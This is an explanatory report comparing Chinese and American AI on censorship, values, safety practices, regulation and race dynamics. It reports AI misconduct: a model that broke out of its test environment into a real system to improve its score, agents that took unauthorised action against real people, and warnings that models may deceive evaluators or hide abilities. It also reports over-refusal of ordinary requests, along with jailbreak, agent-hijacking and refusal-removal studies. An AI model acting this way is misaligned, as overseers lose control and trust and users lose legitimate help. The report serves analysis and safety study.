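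Censorship that developers add in training stays in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Naseh and colleagues found R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight Chinese models refused more when a request concerned China. Most new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese ones, so many people abroad may use a model with these refusals without knowing its origin.

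The effects can extend to requests that don't seem political. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

People who have a model's weights can also undo much of this censorship. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to switch off political refusals in Chinese models without retraining them. The models then often gave balanced answers, so much of the suppressed information must still be in the weights. Unlike someone using DeepSeek's own app, a foreign company that builds on a Chinese model can test for censorship and remove some of it, though slanted answers are harder to find than refusals.

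### Chinese state media in American models

American models also pick up some of the Chinese state's views, although no American law requires it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one route, through training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language collection and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

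Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but less so.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but on questions that weren't about China they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

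State media is a more convincing explanation for the difference between languages than the possibility that people who write in Chinese may think better of China, because the pattern extends to other countries. Where governments control the media more tightly, models' answers in the local language tend to be more favorable to the rulers than their answers in English. The researchers found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a later test of 38 countries, which they report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*.

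Some American models have also followed foreign speech laws where those laws didn't apply. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten models, from five American companies and DeepSeek, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

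American developers can therefore correct their models' refusals, whether these are deliberate or an oversight. Chinese developers have much less freedom to do so, because a public service in China that criticised Xi on request would break the rules. American models are usually the better source on Chinese politics, but they may describe it more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

### Moral judgements, honesty and treatment of users

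To find out whether Chinese models have worse values in general, researchers need to test them on subjects that the government doesn't censor. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other asks whether 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, can ever be justified. Thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered the same questions.

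Haslett and colleagues treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and shifted and rescaled it so that its average was zero. They then compared a person's list, a, with a model's list, b, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern of high and low ratings, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. For the 19 actions, the models' similarity to Chinese people was about 0.30 lower than to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. In the other survey, there was no detectable difference in the gap between Chinese and American models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, had only a small effect.

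Tests using moral dilemmas give a similar result. According to *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025), both Chinese and Western models tend to put truth above loyalty and the community above the individual. The most advanced models from both groups also rarely changed their choices when researchers told them about bad consequences.

Labs in both countries share mostly Western training data, which probably explains much of this. Distillation from American models, which American companies want to stop, may also have made Chinese models' moral views more American.

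An earlier study did find a national difference, with Baidu's Ernie and an early ChatGLM giving more collectivist answers than GPT-3.5 and Gemini. But Haslett and colleagues point out that its only human comparison group was 30 Chinese students. Their own study has much larger samples, though one of its surveys, made up of 36 statements, doesn't distinguish well between Chinese and American respondents. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The results count against the idea that Chinese rule produces a model with alien morals, but resembling Americans in a survey doesn't make a model good.

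Surveys are also weak evidence about honesty, because a model can rank truth above loyalty in a dilemma and still give a false account of Liu Xiaobo. Training a model to mislead people about politics could make it more willing to mislead them about other things. Pan and Xu's results give some reason to doubt this, because on less sensitive questions the Chinese models refused much less and gave answers about as long as the American ones. But those questions were still about Chinese politics, and refusal rates and answer length don't measure honesty. A better test would check current models from both countries for lies, flattery and manipulation on subjects that neither government cares about. Political censorship alone doesn't show how honest a model is when it gives medical advice or reports on its own work.

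Chinese rules give users some protection. The national standard requires companies to let users stop their conversations from being used for training, and suggests that users should be able to find the option within four clicks. Rules announced in April 2026 forbid providers of humanlike AI services, such as companions, from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Companies don't always comply. The 2026 police inspections found privacy agreements that didn't match what companies did and users who hadn't given the required consent. These findings concern how companies handle data, so they provide little evidence about whether a Chinese model treats its users worse than an American one does.

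### AI as a tool for staying in power

The more serious concern about authoritarian AI is what governments could do with it. A model with good values could still help a government do terrible things, and a government could train another model without those values. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that repressive governments have always depended on people to watch and punish others, which limits how far they can go, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, and warns that Chinese exports of surveillance technology help other autocrats.

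Anthropic concludes that democracies should lead in AI, ideally by 12 to 24 months, so that they can set the rules for its use. The company would profit from such a lead, but its point that AI could replace human enforcers doesn't depend on its motives. A state can record far more calls and messages than its officers could review, but language models can review nearly all of them. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against their neighbours, and such refusals would constrain a government less if it could replace them with AI.

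The weaker part of the argument is the claim that this danger makes an American lead necessary. China built the surveillance system in Xinjiang without a frontier language model, and models months behind the best American ones can already sort messages and flag suspected dissidents. Even a two-year American lead would leave the Party with those tools. Such a lead would delay better ones, and might matter more for military power and for which country's technology other governments buy. Anthropic itself acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

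Democracies can also concentrate power. An elected leader who no longer needed large numbers of soldiers, police officers and officials would find it easier to ignore a court or stay in office after losing an election. Independent courts, competitive elections and a free press make this harder than it would be in China, but they rely on people who will enforce a ruling or refuse an unlawful order, and AI might replace those people.

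### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a democratic government can pressure a developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

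The two disputed uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are close to the ones in Anthropic's warning about China. AI surveillance replaces human watchers, and autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might disobey. The US government's refusal to rule out these uses means that Americans can't rely on a developer's terms of use to prevent them. It doesn't prove that the government planned either one, since it may have objected to a supplier setting conditions on the military.

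The contrast with China is still large. Anthropic publicly refused, challenged the government in court, won one of the rulings and kept selling Claude. A Chinese developer that rejected the political content rules couldn't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. The American dispute was also about what the government may do with a model, whereas the Chinese rules restrict what content a model may give the public.

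The contrast is less reassuring because the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If that view prevails, developers that keep some control over how officials use their models could lose government work to those that don't.

The dispute also shows that a company's values can differ from its government's, which makes it harder to compare "American" and "Chinese" AI. If the US leads, powerful models could end up with a company that limits their use or with a government that has rejected those limits. Chinese founders may also disagree with the Party, but they have less freedom to act on it, especially where the Party thinks its hold on power is at stake.

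All these arguments assume that whoever builds a powerful AI can control it. An AI that escaped its developers' control would serve neither the Party nor American voters, whichever country it came from. Some people argue that the Party is more likely than Washington to stop a dangerous project, because it is preoccupied with staying in power and would see an uncontrolled AI as a rival. That motive is plausible, but officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, so Party leaders might not learn of the danger. China's content tests wouldn't necessarily reveal it either, because a model can give every approved answer about politics and still disobey its developers when carrying out a task.

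## Whether Chinese developers take less care over safety

The main Chinese developers publish less about safety than the best American ones and show less evidence of testing for dangerous abilities. Their models' safeguards have also been weak in the available tests. But xAI, the weakest of the large American developers, scores about as badly, and Mistral, the leading French developer, scores worse. Authoritarian government is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although it may make poor practice harder to correct.

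### What companies publish and test

A frontier safety framework is a company's public policy on the most serious risks from its models. It sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies worldwide had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

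The broadest comparison of developers' practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Scores range from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the highest- and lowest-scoring American companies and all three Chinese ones.

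| | Anthropic | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 0.65 (F) | 0.88 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | 0.47 (F) |
| Published its own safety framework | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities, including by outsiders | C+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Plans for extreme risks | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | D− | F |
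| Sharing information | B+ | D | D | D | D− |
| Answered the institute's survey | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The Chinese companies do worst on testing, where the reviewers found almost nothing to assess. They do better on current harms, which covers models' scores on safety tests and companies' records of real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Meta in this category. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

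Even the leading companies have large gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

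The index relies mostly on public information, so it can't easily distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little about it. This may count against Chinese companies, which deal more with regulators and have less of a tradition of publishing safety policies. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose models have been China's best for much of 2026, as well as ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent.

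Z.ai has done more since the reviewers collected their evidence. It released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could also help attackers. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this release and recommends similar methods to other developers. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The framework fills part of the gap that the index found, but it offers general guidance for open-weight developers rather than promises about Z.ai's next model.

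Other Chinese companies have also taken safety steps. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. An earlier issue, #19, reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed voluntary safety commitments. Signing such commitments, which one reviewer called "generic", earned companies little credit in the index.

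### How Chinese models do in direct tests

Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies choose to disclose. The best-known test dates from September 2025, so it is now old. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers sent openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

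CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by giving it instructions that conflicted with its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details.

The US government had an interest in these results. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The 12-fold difference is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the American agents failed, since 12% against 1% would be much less alarming than 96% against 8%. But small choices in the design of the test could not explain a difference as large as that between 94% and 8%.

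DeepSeek's safeguards still had serious weaknesses in 2026. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that one bypass worked unchanged on many different requests. Someone with little skill could therefore get many harmful answers once a more skilled person had shared the method.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, and on ten attempts at the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used before.

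| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser tasks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser tasks in which the model gained the most serious level of control | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

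More important for safety, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. The test doesn't show how much better American safeguards are, because the testers switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public versions have them on.

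Chinese testers have found similar problems. A major state-affiliated think tank concluded that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI's monitoring project scores models for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Over the year covered by *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell.

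That fall suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they try, but progress has been uneven. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold.

### What changes when developers publish the weights

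The developer of an open-weight model can't screen requests, ban users or fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the operator of a closed model can. Once someone downloads the model, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into it.

That protection is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. The model can write these examples itself, so an attacker doesn't have to collect them. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have recovered such knowledge by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model for an ordinary purpose.

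The safeguards on the largest open-weight models have some practical protection, because retraining one of these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But a single well-equipped group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to download. The most durable defence known is to remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Even this doesn't help if a user supplies the missing information or lets the model search for it.

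The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights if the risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed. Yellow models need a restricted or staged release, and developers should not release red ones. Testers should judge an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do, so it should reach the danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model would.

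The framework is much weaker on loss of control, which it leaves out on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. Its own reasoning gives reason to doubt that, because if a model turned out to act dangerously by itself, the developer of a closed model could shut the service down, but nobody could recall every copy of an open one.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Independent researchers can inspect the model, and companies can use it to look for flaws in their own systems without sending sensitive code to a supplier. The relevant risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do. Kimi K3 added less danger than a public release of the best American models without safeguards would have.

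The added danger grows as open-weight models improve. AISI warned in July that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). AISI's estimate of the lag implies a window of four to seven months. An American company that restricts a dangerous model therefore gives defenders time, but only until someone publishes an equally capable one.

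### What the law requires

China's binding rules on AI services focus on content, privacy and other present harms. Its first national standards on AI security had the same focus and did not address emerging frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, which also reported no rush to pass a general AI law. A revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but gives developers no new binding duties, as *AI Safety in China #23* explains.

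Official documents, however, discuss loss of control at length. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse users' instructions or take resources without permission. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and calls for AI to stay under human control at all times.

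The same document makes promoting innovation the first priority and says regulators should leave room for mistakes. It acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the previous version's remedy for open-source risks unsatisfying because it amounted to telling developers to assess the spread of security flaws more thoroughly.

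Framework 3.0 isn't law, but companies have reason to follow it because the regulator that guided work on it also decides whether they may offer a chatbot to the public. In 华侨网's broadcast transcript *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies.

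China has gone further on AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and gave users the final say over an agent's decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. Other planned standards cover subjects such as security testing and links between agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

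China has outside safety testing, but some of it is voluntary. *ChinAI #351* reports that CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. The government has also allowed the release of strong open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

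An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May said Chinese officials had moved AI safety much higher on their agenda but hadn't made up their minds about it. The think tank that tested coding models accepts that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

American developers face more specific duties on frontier risks, mainly under state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws in force or forthcoming.

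American companies updated their frameworks as deadlines under these US and EU laws approached, so the comparison in the table partly reflects legal pressure rather than greater care. SB 53 covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. That is ten times the European threshold, which only four Chinese developers had passed by Epoch AI's estimates. Most Chinese labs have therefore faced no equivalent duty at home or in California.

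Federal policy is less predictable. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters argued that the United States would lose to China without it (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The ban didn't become law. Yet in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend the model, citing national security. Beijing is not known to have intervened as forcefully against a Chinese frontier model because of its dangerous abilities.

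### Which explanation fits the evidence

Authoritarian government doesn't appear to be the main reason for weak safety, because companies in democracies score about the same as Chinese ones at a similar stage. Six companies rank below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the index. The three Chinese ones average 0.74 points, and the other three, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77. Chinese companies also differ from one another under the same government. Z.ai answered the survey and later made a staged release, while DeepSeek didn't respond and had the lowest score of the three.

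Six companies are too few to rule out an effect of government on developers' safety practices, and there are plausible ways it could weaken them. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Korea Times reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, counts threats to China's political and ideological security among the risks of AI. A lab that spends time making its models politically acceptable has less time to make them hard to misuse.

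Political control also discourages people from raising problems. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no clear public channel for whistleblowers, and an employee who warned journalists about a dangerous model would take a greater risk in China than in California. The index's reviewers found that Chinese companies mostly wait for government instructions on extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". But this could help if Beijing decided to act, because the companies would probably comply quickly.

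Lack of money explains little. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai, yet their safety scores are almost identical. Meta and xAI are also rich. Staff shortages may matter more at a small lab such as DeepSeek, where safety work competes with training the next model for the same few researchers and chips. Even there, writing a policy and answering a survey would take very little work.

Open release explains why weak safeguards are more dangerous in Chinese models, but not why the safeguards are weak. Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks before the planned release of its weights. The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation complied with an average of only 8% of malicious requests, even though one of them was open-weight, but that model could have complied more often than the average. Openness may have an indirect effect, since a developer has less reason to pay for strong safeguards that users can remove.

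The explanation that best fits the pattern is that Chinese developers trail the frontier. The three companies with the strongest models have the three highest safety scores, and the companies behind them score much lower regardless of country. Leaders are the first to find dangerous abilities in their models, so they need tests and restrictions earlier. A follower can argue that its model adds little to what is already available, and the framework by Tse and colleagues recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. Followers may also rush testing, but outsiders can't see how much time Chinese labs allow for it.

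People who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously founded Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that may explain the companies' safety teams, and so the ranking, better than their lead does. If so, Chinese labs would not automatically become more careful as they caught up. Still, Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's new limits on cyberattacks are early signs that they might become more careful, because both came after the labs' models had moved closer to the frontier.

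Being ahead doesn't make a company safe, either. Lawsuits blame OpenAI and Google for deaths linked to chatbots, and a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. TC260's framework describes an unnamed developer's model, which broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. More capable agents can do more damage when precautions fail, so a leading lab needs better safeguards than a trailing one to keep the danger the same.

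## Whether the two countries are in an arms race, and what that does to safety

The US government says it is racing China for dominance in AI, and it has loosened rules on American companies partly for that reason. The Chinese government also competes hard, especially over chips, but there is little public evidence that it is trying to reach general or superhuman AI first. In an arms race, each side speeds up because it fears the other's gain, and both end up less safe. By that definition, the two countries are partly in an arms race and could enter a full one if Beijing starts to behave as Washington expects.

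### The security dilemma

A country can start an arms race without wanting one. If it builds weapons only to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure of that and may build more in response. The first country then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of an AI race can produce a real one in this way, because each government treats the other's investment as a sign of aggression.

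AI is especially prone to this problem because it can't be counted the way planes or missiles can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise, so the two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

People who favour racing usually have a harsher situation in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with made-up scores, which the table applies to the two countries.

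| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

The United States and China each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

That result depends on the score of 4 for racing alone. Suppose a country that races alone might lose control of the AI it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5. Each country then does better to hold back if the other does, though it should still race if the other races. With these scores, a country should hold back if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. The exact figure means little. But promises and inspections can change the outcome of this second game, whereas in the first they are useless unless someone punishes cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think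 racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, partly because each country can influence whether the other races.

Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt everyone, and finds that competitors may press on "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The clearest case is a country that is sure its rival will race, because holding back would protect it from its own mistakes but not from its rival's.

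### A model of cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race affects safety. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

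The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses

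safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead / e)

where the lead is the gap in capability between the first team and the second. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That is better than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win, so it would cut corners and overtake.

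The number of teams matters because the leader usually has a smaller lead when more teams compete. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1). The table shows this lead and the resulting chance of disaster under the model's formulas.

| Teams | Expected lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
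|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% | 82% |

These percentages are based on the assumption that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, so they aren't forecasts. If capability ranged up to 5 instead of 1, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 would be 19% with two teams and 58% with ten.

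In the model, a policy that widens the lead can also reduce safety if it increases enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 but the second team's enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Chip controls could have this effect, since they hold back Chinese labs but also anger the Chinese government.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public, 56% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. Frontier developers are closest to the first case, because public leaderboards show roughly how capable each developer's models are.

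### Where the model misleads

The risk in the table is much higher with ten developers than with two only because every team has the same chance of being near the top. Once capabilities are known, the formula depends only on the gap between first and second. Baidu and Meituan put almost no pressure on Anthropic while they are far behind it. One Chinese lab close to the frontier matters more than twenty that are a year or more behind, so a count of "dozens" of Chinese developers is of very little use for judging safety.

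In the model, each team's capability is also independent of the others'. In practice, followers learn from leaders. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. A leader that cuts corners to go faster may therefore gain less of a lead than in the model, because some of its progress helps its rivals.

Another simplification is that all teams dislike each other equally. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a more detailed model could vary this, which could change the result. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 1. By the same calculation, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 against the American rival, but only up to 0.3 against the Chinese one. The more distant competitor would then do more harm to safety. This is the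 best reason to worry about China even when American companies hold the top places, but it depends on Chinese developers or officials seeing an American success as a disaster.

Finally, the model assumes that one team wins outright. Arbel and Tokson think real AI competition has no finish line, because rivals soon copy any advance. They accept that AI able to improve itself could give the leader a lasting advantage, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit it. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and say the use of AI coding agents to build AI is arguably an early stage of self-improvement. If they are right, the single-winner assumption is more realistic than it looks.

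### Other dangers of a race

Racing could also harm safety in ways the model leaves out. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for research on keeping AI under control, make governments and companies more secretive, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Some officials already accept a trade-off between speed and safety. According to Arbel and Tokson, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend.

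A race could also lead to war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might attack the rival's data centres first, or hand more military decisions to AI to save time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still seems harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its territory.

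There are two serious arguments that racing could help safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the extra time for alignment. The model partly supports this, because its leader takes more care when further ahead. But a real leader might use its lead to get even further ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use it for alignment.

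The other argument is that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, and can also use them as research assistants, so slower AI progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument but reject racing. The argument is a good reason not to stop work on AI altogether, but a weak reason to race, because researchers also need time to study each model before the next one arrives.

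### Whether China is racing to general AI

Official Chinese plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the most comprehensive plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies over decades and had no single winner.

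The Chinese government's actions fit these plans. To race for AGI, it would probably have to concentrate the country's scarce chips in one project, and it hasn't done so. It has also discouraged purchases of foreign chips, which would be an odd choice if it thought the next two years would decide everything. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to let China buy the H200.

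The companies are more ambitious, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Transformer notes that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by this spring, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will ever become AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think true AGI needs a body and must learn by acting in the physical world.

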